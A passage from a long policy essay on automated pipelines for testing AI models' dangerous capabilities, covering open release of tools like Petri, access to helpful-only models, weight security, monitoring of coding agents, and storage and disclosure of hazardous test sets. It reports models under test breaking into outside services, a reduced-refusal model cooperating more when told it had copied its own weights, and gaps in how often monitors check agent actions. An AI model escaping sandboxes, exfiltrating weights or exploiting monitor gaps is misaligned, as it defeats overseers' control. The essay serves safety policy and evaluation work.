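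*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that developers and governments increasingly cite trials like this one in decisions about releasing models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found few experiments on how much AI helps people do harm, and reports that companies' methods differ too much to compare. As a result, one underpowered trial has a lot of influence on these decisions. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices the skills of virologists, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much a specially trained 2026 model would help a skilled group.

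The risk also depends on who is attempting the misuse. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* separates ordinary people, small committed groups with some equipment, and states. An ordinary person could run a survey but probably not a costly training programme, while a state could build its own pipeline. A public tool would probably help small committed groups most. The paper's example of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

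### Releasing the pipelines openly

Researchers have nevertheless made several pipelines freely available, including Automated Capability Discovery, Bloom and Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). In *Petri*, one model questions a second through long simulated conversations and a third scores them. Jin and colleagues released the framework and detailed scores for *FUSE* but restricted access to its hazardous prompts and answers.

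Anthropic says it released *Petri* because models have more possible behaviours than any one group can check, and building each test by hand takes too long. It reports that one experiment took about 15 minutes to set up with the tool, compared with more than an afternoon before. AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and independent researchers have also used the tool. Open tools also let outsiders examine the tests. For example, Anthropic found that GPT-5 as a judge tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. A developer that used only its own private judge could easily miss a bias like this.

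Releasing *Petri* also helps people with worse motives. Its published comparison of 14 models includes a score for cooperating with human misuse, and one of its example instructions has the questioning model seek help with a murder. Anthropic also revised the questioning model to give up less easily after a refusal, and safety testers and attackers both need this persistence. Lu and colleagues point out that developers could fix any weakness the loop found in a model's guardrails, but an attacker who found one would not report it.

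Still, withholding the code for a general pipeline would probably not protect much, because the loop is simple enough for a competent programmer to rebuild from Lu and colleagues' description. There seems to be no published case of an attack using one of these tools. *Petri* also depends on people for its ideas. Anthropic says that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, and that the tool may struggle where a scenario requires specialised knowledge. Someone who wanted to use it for weapons work would need to supply the expertise.

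Openly releasing the general tools therefore looks justified, since their benefits are already visible and the added danger is mostly hypothetical. The case is much weaker for releasing a version with an unrestricted generator and expert scoring rules for weapons tasks. Jin and colleagues' compromise fits this distinction, but *FUSE* accepts new fields as plug-in modules, so anyone who already had hazardous prompts could add them without permission.

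The balance could change without any change to the code. Anthropic described *Petri*'s limits in October 2025, but users can replace the questioning model with a better one as soon as one is released. Nobody can recall the public copies if a later model turns out to be good at inventing dangerous scenarios. Before releasing a pipeline, a team could run it with the strongest available model on a harmless but difficult field, then ask specialists whether any of the output would otherwise have required an expert to write. Repeating this check with each new generation of models would at least show when the need for human expertise had started to disappear.

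## Who may use unrestricted models and the pipelines built on them

Keeping a discovery pipeline's code secret achieves little because the code is so easy to rebuild. The model inside the pipeline is easier to control, at least while it stays on the developer's own computers. A developer can give someone access to a helpful-only version or to the ordinary model with its filters off, which will still refuse some requests. Anthropic has described its practice with both, and has given access to filter-free models far more widely than to helpful-only ones.

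### Helpful-only models inside the companies

Anthropic said in its *Risk Report* of February 2026 that it makes a reduced-refusal version of each production model it tests. Its staff use these versions for dangerous capability evaluations in fields such as biology, to learn what an attacker could do with a stolen model or a very effective way round the safeguards. They also use them to produce training data for the company's filters and to play users with dangerous knowledge in automated audits of other models. In these audits the reduced-refusal model writes the attacker's half of the conversation, which is much of what a test generator does.

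Anthropic's staff also generally do not use these models in Claude Code (the company's programming tool), for everyday advice, or anywhere that would give them as much opportunity for sabotage as ordinary models have. They generally do not use them to grade other models' behaviour either. Anthropic found that a reduced-refusal model was much more lenient towards models that had cooperated with harmful requests. A pipeline that used one helpful-only model as both generator and judge could have the same problem when the judge had to rate harm as well as accuracy.

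"Generally" allows exceptions. The passage on these models does not specify who can approve an exception, which employees can use the models, or whether anyone logs their requests.

xAI disclosed less. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it removes safeguards when it tests for chemical, biological and cyber abilities, but not who may use the resulting version, how it logs their use or how it protects the weights. With those safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored at least 60% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22.1%, so that version would be well worth stealing. OpenAI has published results for helpful-only versions of several models, and it kept its deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b private. For open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, rules about staff matter much less after release, because anyone can remove the refusals.

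Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's security would help people trying to defeat it, but a developer could tell a regulator what it doesn't tell the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that they send the indicators of insider threats to regulators in confidence. A helpful-only version of a new model is arguably riskier than the ordinary one, so such a rule could cover it.

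### Filter-free models for customers and contractors

Anthropic's real-time filters block help with biological weapons but can also hinder legitimate research, so the company exempts some customers after reviewing them manually. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it examines an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Since November 2025 it has approved individual employees of large organisations instead of exempting all of them at once. It has also considered whether a customer's activities could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

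The table combines the February figures with a later disclosure, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

| Group | What they could use | Number of people | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large life sciences company | Models without real-time filters | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Other exempt customers | Models without real-time filters | A few hundred | Anthropic |
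| US government users of Claude Gov | Models trained to refuse less, no filters required | No fixed limit | US government |
| Contractors who rated and tested models, May 2025 to April 2026 | Models without biological filters | About 50,000 | Outside vendors |

The contractors had this access by mistake. A setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms and the logs that would have let anyone notice. Anthropic published its February report while the error was still in place, and the report's count of exempt users left out a group five times the size of the largest one listed. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

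Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during those eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

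This is fairly reassuring, but staff sampled red-teaming transcripts the least, and an attacker would most likely hide there. Anthropic thinks that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts (about 8%). Asking for weapons advice is part of a red-teamer's job, so even reading all of them might not have separated a spy from a diligent employee.

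Access to Claude Gov depends on the government's checks. Users need a security clearance and must work from accredited networks. But millions of Americans hold clearances, and Anthropic wrote in February that it was not monitoring use of the model. In tests, Claude Gov also cooperated with some kinds of misuse that the company had not meant to permit.

### What outside testers receive

Outside testers have had different levels of access. For Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week to test GPT-5.5 with its biology filter off but its refusal training in place. AISI has tested models from both companies without their cyber filters.

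AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Under the agreements, it was to receive access to major new models before and after release. The public announcement did not specify whether those models would come without safeguards.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had a different kind of access. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. This let METR judge whether the company had good reasons for each redaction. Reviewers cannot check the rules for helpful-only models by testing a model, but with this kind of access they could check them without making them public.

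Testers have a strong case for receiving at least a helpful-only version with the filters off. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb requires a test of the most a model can do, and refusals can prevent this. During SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5, three of its experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model, but in the specialist fields of two of them it refused so readily that they had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge. They could describe its caution fairly well, but an attacker who stole the weights could train that caution away, and SecureBio had no way of knowing what the model could do without it.

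Anthropic relied on the same reasoning when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The ordinary model refused, so Anthropic had to test the helpful-only version to conclude that the model fell well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself. An outside tester with only the ordinary version could not have checked that conclusion.

Developers also have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Each outside account is one more that a thief could break into. Supporting an outside team takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. A helpful-only model behaves differently from the released model, so its test results are easy to misread. Developers may also worry about bad publicity, but that is a poor reason to weaken a safety test.

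The security argument is weaker than it looks. A tester using the model through the developer's servers never holds the weights, and the developer can log each request and cancel the account at any time. Six vetted virologists using a helpful-only model for a week seem unlikely to be more dangerous than 10,000 employees of one company using a model without filters all year. The employees' model still refuses some requests, but Anthropic acknowledged in February that people can easily get around refusal training alone in most of today's models.

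A discovery pipeline would need more than a week's access to the model being tested. Its generator may also need to be unrestricted, and the developer would have to let an outsider send it thousands of hazardous requests, which would look the same as an attack. The developer could avoid giving the tester an account by running the whole pipeline on its own computers while the tester chose the threats and read the results, but the tester would then have to trust the developer to run it honestly.

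### Tiered release

Developers have started to apply the same distinction to their commercial products. In 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

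OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber abilities under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

Giving unrestricted models to vetted users first lets defenders work with them before attackers have anything comparable. A software company, for example, can find and fix flaws in its own products. Test writers would fit naturally as another group of vetted users, and the developer would already have a process for checking them.

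People who need access don't always apply in time. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's safety documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that customers can get exemptions from its cyber safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. He was baffled that Hugging Face had apparently not gotten one before the July break-in and had tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He was relying on press reports, so the details may be wrong. But a company hacked on a Saturday can't wait for a manual review, and small firms are the least likely to have arranged one beforehand.

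Tiered access also lets a company choose who tests its models. A developer that disliked an evaluator's last report could delay approving that evaluator's next application. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but outsiders have no way to find out when access depends on the developer's goodwill.

### Insiders

The risk of an account being misused or stolen grows with the number of users, even when nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each user has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing an account or letting someone steal it. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 0.3% with 300 users, nearly 10% with 10,000, and about 39% with 50,000. The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, and careful vetting would lower the risk per user, but the calculation shows why it is better to approve employees individually than to exempt a whole company.

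Anthropic has already had a small case of unauthorized use. The Next Web reports that in spring 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any weights, but a person with access to a model can get answers from it without them.

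### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights is worse than misuse of an account, because the developer can no longer log requests or cut off the thief's access. In February, Anthropic described controls on its more capable models: a second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved devices can connect, and limits on outgoing data make copying files of several terabytes slow and conspicuous. Anthropic protects modified versions of a model at the same level as the original, which would cover helpful-only versions.

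Stealing the helpful-only weights instead of the ordinary ones would probably save a thief only one step. The thief could remove the refusals from the ordinary weights with some further training, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that this reduced a large model's quality only slightly. The thief would be free of the real-time filters in either case, since they are separate programs that run on the developer's computers.

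Anthropic wrote in February that the protection did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who can access the systems that process the weights. It said stopping them would require more investment in security than it had yet made. These attackers are also among the people most able to use a stolen model.

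For models that could significantly help well-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons, the February report recommended that the industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which aims to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic judged that its models did not yet have that capability. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report changed the test from whether a model can "significantly help" to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It also conceded that the company's models may give significant help but do not meet the new test. Under the February wording, that concession would arguably have triggered the recommendation for stronger security. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new test, but the timing looks bad.

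### Weaker security at the testers

When an evaluator holds both an archive of dangerous probes and an account for a model without safeguards, the questions and a means of answering them are in the same place. The evaluator usually has a smaller security team than the developer, and sometimes has none.

After the summer's break-ins by models under test, Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It resumed the tests after asking every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

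By default, the tests now have to run in a sealed environment that connects only to the model, with the access keys stored outside the environment. Before every evaluation, testers check the configuration and have the model try to escape while people watch closely. Instructions must be orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment that could turn out to be false. A monitor given the limits of the exercise tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and it stops the run and alerts a person if the model crosses those limits.

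These rules are sensible, and most would work in a discovery pipeline. The exception is Anthropic's request that testers confirm each challenge is solvable in principle. Anthropic asks for this because models are more likely to look for a way out of the test environment when they can't finish the task. A human author can usually confirm that a task is solvable by solving it. A pipeline that generates thousands of tasks would need a working solution to each, and the tester would then hold a set of verified attacks. The tester could delete each solution after checking it, or accept that some tasks are impossible and rely on the sealed environment to contain the model.

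Anthropic has so far aimed these commitments at cyber tests, and it has not explained how it checks that they are kept. A biology pipeline with no tools or network access has less need for a sealed environment, but the evaluator's stored transcripts would be more worth stealing.

### AI agents with staff access

AI developers' own agents now do much of their programming, often with the permissions of the employee who started them. In February, Anthropic wrote that most of its staff automatically approved Claude Code's edits and simple commands, and that when they did review commands, they often missed simple attempts at disguise because nearly everything they saw was harmless. Another model checked at least 10% of the agents' edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. After further filtering, a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20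 full transcripts.

Each check covers everything the agent has done in the session so far, so an early harmful act has many chances to be caught. If each action has a 10% chance of triggering a check, a harmful act followed by 20 more actions goes unchecked about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). A harmful act at the end of a session goes unchecked 90% of the time. The checking model also misses some of the harmful acts it reads, though it caught at least 91% of the planted attacks in each of Anthropic's trials. It reviews actions only after they happen, so it could not have stopped an agent from copying a file.

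A helpful-only model would be a bad choice for such an agent. Anthropic's reduced-refusal model was significantly more cooperative when its instructions described it as having already copied its own weights out of the company. This makes the rule against using these models in Claude Code one of the more important restrictions in the February report. A discovery pipeline's generator has to write and run code, so it would need either an exception to that rule or an environment with no path to the company's other systems.

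By August, Anthropic had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the August report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

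### How long restriction helps

All these rules apply to models that a developer keeps on its own computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If AISI's estimate holds for GPT-6 Astra, a model with similar cyber skills could become free to download between January and April 2027, and users could then remove its refusals.

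A delay of four to seven months is useful in cybersecurity, because a software company can use the restricted model in that time to fix many of the worst flaws in its software. The delay helps much less in biology, where vulnerabilities are harder to fix. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need an AI model's help for weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so the delay might last about as long as one attempt.

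The gap may also be longer than these figures suggest, because they compare models on the market and leave out some of the best models, which developers keep to themselves. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for instance, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the company plans to use it only internally. Access rules protect the helpful-only versions of such models for longest. The gap could close quickly if somebody stole one of these models, or widen if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

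The short gap also weakens the case for giving outside testers a developer's helpful-only model as a generator. They could instead use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, which would be some months behind but would need nobody's permission, and run its probes on the newest model with the filters off. This generator would have the faults found in models like Jinx-32B, and because it is older, it might write tests that are too easy for the newest models. An attacker can build the same generator, but to learn the newest model's score on each probe, he would also need to run the probes against that model or read the testers' results.

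## How dangerous task sets are stored, shared and published

A discovery pipeline produces an archive that an attacker would want and that other scientists need to examine before they can trust the results. The team running it can keep the archive secret, publish it, or show different parts to different people. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends the last approach, based on discussions among its member companies and outside experts.

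### Three tiers of disclosure

Anyone may read the Forum's public tier. The next tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. The private tier is for the few people who need to act on the information, usually the developer and the evaluator, and sometimes a national security agency. By default, information should reach a wider group only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard.

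The Forum's list does not include transcripts, scoring rules or results on single probes. The table puts them in the tier that seems to fit best, so those placements are inferences.

| Pipeline product | Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the method, models tested, overall scores | Public | Unless they expose a weakness that an attacker could use |
| An example probe | Public | With hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, blacked out |
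| Detailed method, including how testers got the most out of the model | Trusted networks | The effort involved, such as hours spent, can be public |
| Threat description that the generator works from | Trusted networks | Mostly private for the most severe threats |
| Scores for each probe | Trusted networks | Private if they reveal a weakness |
| Full set of probes and scoring rules | Private | Trusted networks may sometimes receive them |
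| Transcripts with harmful answers | Private | |
| Known weaknesses of a model | Private | Until the developer fixes them, or for a set time such as 12 months |

Four of the Forum's eleven public items, including the names of the models tested, can move to a more restricted tier if the results are bad. This makes sense for any single report, but if developers publish reassuring results in full and alarming ones only in outline, the public record will be biased toward the reassuring ones. Omissions can also reveal bad results. If a company names its models in nine reports but not in the tenth, readers will guess that the tenth had bad results.

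The advice on naming models is also hard to apply. The Forum wants reports to avoid drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, but it says that a report should name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help. The B3 team's decision to hide the name of its compliant open-source model fits the first recommendation but conflicts with the second.

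The 12-month limit on secrecy gives a developer time to fix or retire a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The limit doesn't suit an open-weight model, because old copies keep the weakness for as long as anyone has them.

### Screening a test or restricting it

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the multiple-choice test described in *The WMDP Benchmark* because they thought that private tests held back research on reducing misuse and that each covered only a few routes to harm. The test had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 per question.

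Li and colleagues sorted information into three levels: general science, expert knowledge that could contribute to a weapon, and directly hazardous instructions. To make the test publishable, they drew its questions from the second level. Some questions cover work that would come before a dangerous project, and others cover a neighbouring subject or a single component. Specialists flagged sensitive questions and checked each other's decisions, and the team reviewed the set against US export rules. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question.

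This screening limits what a score can show. Li and colleagues argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Publication also let other people use the questions for their own purposes. Dombrowski and colleagues used them to measure what altered models know, and OpenAI used some of them to train its deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b. No one can withdraw a question after publication. Later versions of WMDP have 3,668 questions, but people who downloaded the first version still have all 4,157.

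SecureBio has been more guarded with its Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a July 2026 version with 279 questions that virology experts wrote and reviewed. Reflection, Beam's developer, ran only 107 of them because the other 172 need images.

SecureBio published a paper about the test but appears to supply the questions to developers without posting them openly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection have all reported scores on some version. SecureBio describes several of its newer tests as non-public in its *2025 in Review*. Restricting access makes it easier to keep the questions out of models' training data, where they would inflate scores. But every developer that runs the test may hold a copy, and a leak from any one of them could expose the questions.

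In both projects, human experts decided what to leave out. With an automatic generator, people have to screen the probes after they are written, and screening costs far more than generating them. A pipeline's owner will therefore be tempted to restrict access to the archive and skip most of the screening. A leak would then release everything, including probes that nobody has read.

### Who should hold the archive

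Restricted material needs an organisation to look after it. *Biorisk-gym* compares four possible hosts.

In the first arrangement, each developer builds and runs its own tool, and the tasks and transcripts never leave the company. The largest developers already handle such tests in roughly this way. The most dangerous material stays where it is needed, but the few specialists are spread across several companies. Each company also has a perhaps unconscious incentive to write tests that its own models will pass. No company can test what an attacker might do by combining its model with a competitor's.

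A government body could hold one shared library instead and test the models that developers submit. Governments already have classification systems and formal access controls, and the specialists could all work on the same tests. *Biorisk-gym* raises concerns that governments are slow, that none can currently test every major release, and that most have uncertain legal power to make developers submit their models. Cooperation between countries is at an early stage.

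A company could also build the tool and license it to developers. Sales would pay for maintenance, and customers would know whom to hold responsible. But the company would have reason to write the tests its customers want and to advertise its methods. Its security would probably be weaker than a government's. The team thinks these problems probably rule out licensing for biological material.

The fourth host is a non-profit organisation that gives vetted researchers access under formal agreements and publishes only overall results. It would be independent of the developers and faster than a government. But a single failure could compromise the archive's security and lose the public's trust in the tests. The organisation would also need steady funding, and sharing with other countries could become a political problem.

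This comparison comes from a weekend hackathon, but it matches events fairly well. Neither government bodies nor rich developers are reliably careful hosts. In July 2026, agents being tested by AISI, a government body, attacked real outside services. Anthropic, a rich developer, left biological filters off for its contractors for eleven months.

The team favours keeping different products in different places but hasn't worked out which should go where. It expects setting up the institutions to take years and wants that work to start alongside the technical work. One reasonable division would leave transcripts with the developer whose model wrote them and place threat descriptions and scoring rules with a government body or non-profit.

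An outside host that tests a closed model cannot keep its probes entirely to itself, because it has to send each one to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it and later use it in training, perhaps by accident. An agreement to delete the records would help, though the host would have trouble checking that the developer had kept to it. Scoring rules are easier to protect, because the host can run the judge on its own computers.

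### Where the law controls the text itself

For some subjects, the law limits what a tester can share or even hold, and a promise of careful storage may not be enough.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act redefined. The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers often call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists. The definition does not mention who produced the data, so it plausibly covers a probe or scoring rule that a model writes, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

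The closest precedent is probably a 1979 case in which the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had put it together largely from unclassified sources and interviews, much as a model generating tests might combine public facts. The government dropped the case within months, after similar information appeared elsewhere, so higher courts never settled the scope of the "born secret" rule.

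The main criminal penalties for passing on Restricted Data apply to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or who have reason to believe that passing it on would do so. A careful tester who accidentally generated some would probably not commit that crime by storing it. But the tester would have a nuclear secret on an ordinary computer and no safe way to confirm it. Only officials with clearances can say whether a design detail is accurate, and their answer might itself be classified. Government laboratories therefore seem the only sensible place for a pipeline that writes test questions about nuclear weapons.

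Export controls are more likely to affect task sets in biology and chemistry. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, while the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and related technical data. Both control information based on what it describes and who receives it, so they should apply to machine-generated text just as they do to human writing. An American developer that sent a detailed scoring rule to a British institute could be exporting controlled technology. Showing it to a foreign colleague in California could also count as an export.

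The Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to information that is freely available to the public. A team may therefore need a licence to share a task set privately with a foreign partner, but not to post the same set online. If the team follows only these regulations, it could find publication legally simpler than the trusted-network sharing that the Forum recommends. The arms regulations are stricter and can require approval before publication.

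Simply possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in Britain, and a good motive is not a general excuse. Testers who check whether an image generator can produce such images could therefore break the law if it does. Britain has responded with new offences and an exemption for authorised testers.

A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the Act makes it an offence to have AI models optimised to create abuse images. The Act also extends an existing ban on manuals for abusers to cover AI-generated abuse material. This extended ban is the part most likely to apply to text, and it might cover a scoring rule that explained how to make such images, even if a tester wrote the rule for a safety test.

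The exemption comes from amendments that the Home Office minister David Hanson proposed in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes a "technology testing defence" that also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Under the proposal, ministers can write regulations that give the defence to people they have authorised. The government also planned a group of experts in AI and child safety to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks during testing and support the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

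Testers should not assume that these rules already apply. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, reports that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 but only certain parts took effect on 29 June. In August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the offence covering image generators in England and Wales as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A tester's protection depends on regulations and personal authorisation, so neither the text of the Act nor good intentions would be enough.

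The British scheme also has features that would suit weapons archives: a named list of testers, an outside group that checks their storage, and attention to the people who have to read the material.

### Reporting on tests that outsiders cannot see

When a developer keeps a test secret, outsiders can't check its results. They can't tell whether the questions are hard, whether the answers are right, or whether the developer left out the tasks on which the model did worst.

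In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that was meant to reduce this problem. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, charities and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. Among other things, it should describe the threat that a test concerns, the number of questions, who wrote the answer key, which safeguards were on, how many times the model took the test, and how well human experts did.

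STREAM doesn't require developers to publish anything dangerous. They should give at least one example question and answer, but can black out major parts. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the trait to be enhanced and every step of the answer. Readers can still see how long the hidden steps are, and that the question asks for a detailed laboratory plan and is about average in difficulty for the test. A developer can show other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a safety institute, and loses no points if that body confirms them in the report.

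This solution moves the problem of trust to the independent body, which often depends on the developer for access. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test could therefore still score well.

STREAM would need some changes to cover a discovery pipeline. It calls for the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, but a generated test's key may have no human author. A report could instead name the generator and state whether its safeguards were on, how many tasks it refused to write, and what share of the finished tasks a specialist checked. STREAM already calls for similar details about an automatic judge, including whether anyone compared its marks with human graders' marks.

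Developers were far from meeting the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

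All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the reports they scored came out before it, so the companies had not yet seen the rules. But the researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and they asked the companies to comment on the scores. Some omissions are also hard to explain by security concerns. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but included no redacted examples, although OpenAI had published redacted examples of this kind in 2024.

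A secret test can mislead readers even when its scores are published, as the o3 report shows. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 an early version of SecureBio's virology test and asked them to pick one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later used its own harder format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but readers without the questions could not have known that the models would score differently in another one. They found out because SecureBio, an independent organisation, also had the test.

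An independent reviewer could check a generated archive by reading a random sample. If they read 59 probes and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the archive was faulty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Crowd workers judged roughly 8% of the probes from Lu and colleagues' pipeline unclear or invalid. At that rate, the reviewer would expect to find about five faulty probes in the sample. Reading the sample at ten minutes per probe would take one specialist about ten hours.

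The developer could also compute a digital fingerprint of the archive, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish it before testing a model. The reviewer could then confirm that nobody had removed probes after seeing the scores. Neither check would reveal the tasks the generator refused to write, so the reviewer would also need the log of refusals.

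## Ways to automate testing with less hazardous material

A tester can automate much of the work without letting an unrestricted model freely explore weapons topics. Some alternatives change the subject of the tasks, and others limit what the generator invents or what the pipeline keeps. None removes every hazard, so a sensible pipeline would combine several.

### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

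A proxy task replaces the dangerous subject with a harmless one. Experts have to decide which skills matter and which harmless tasks require them, but an ordinary model should then be able to write many of the questions.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes two such tests, which Meta built with outside specialists. For the test on laboratory protocols, the specialists chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. They wrote detailed protocols for obtaining and growing each organism, then added versions for other methods and local conditions, for a total of 60. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions, some of which involve identifying a missing step. Models rarely refused to answer, and even gpt-oss refused only 3–4% of the questions in the two tests.

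If tests use harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones, a leaked archive of those tests would mostly give an attacker questions about the harmless ones. The list that matches each stand-in to a dangerous organism would still be sensitive, but the tester can store it separately because the generator doesn't need it.

Ackerman and colleagues deliberately avoided stand-ins in B3. They point out that there is less public information on laboratory work with a dangerous, controlled pathogen than with a common bacterium, but plenty on the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model may therefore have learned about the two in different ways, so its score on the harmless one could overstate or understate its ability with the dangerous one. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They ran their prompts once with a range of bacteria and once with three of the most dangerous, then pooled the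 answers without comparing the two sets.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes describing each task along many dimensions, calculating how similar the tasks are, and trusting a proxy only if it predicts performance on similar tasks. The suggested threshold is an R² above 0.25 on new data, so the proxy must explain more than a quarter of the variation in the other scores. That is a low bar, and extrapolating from harmless tasks to dangerous ones would still be a guess.

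Researchers can test a harmless proxy in a real laboratory, which they could not responsibly do with a weapon. Liu and colleagues did this with their robot-programming task, which a computer normally scores in simulation. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write the programs, with a person passing error messages back to it. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly, though three is a very small sample. The model had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it did not always check its own work there.

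### Expert outlines that a model varies

Anthropic found models poor at inventing scenarios for *Petri*, but reported in October 2025 that they were effective at turning one written scenario into a set of similar ones. This suggests having people write the original scenario and a model write the variations.

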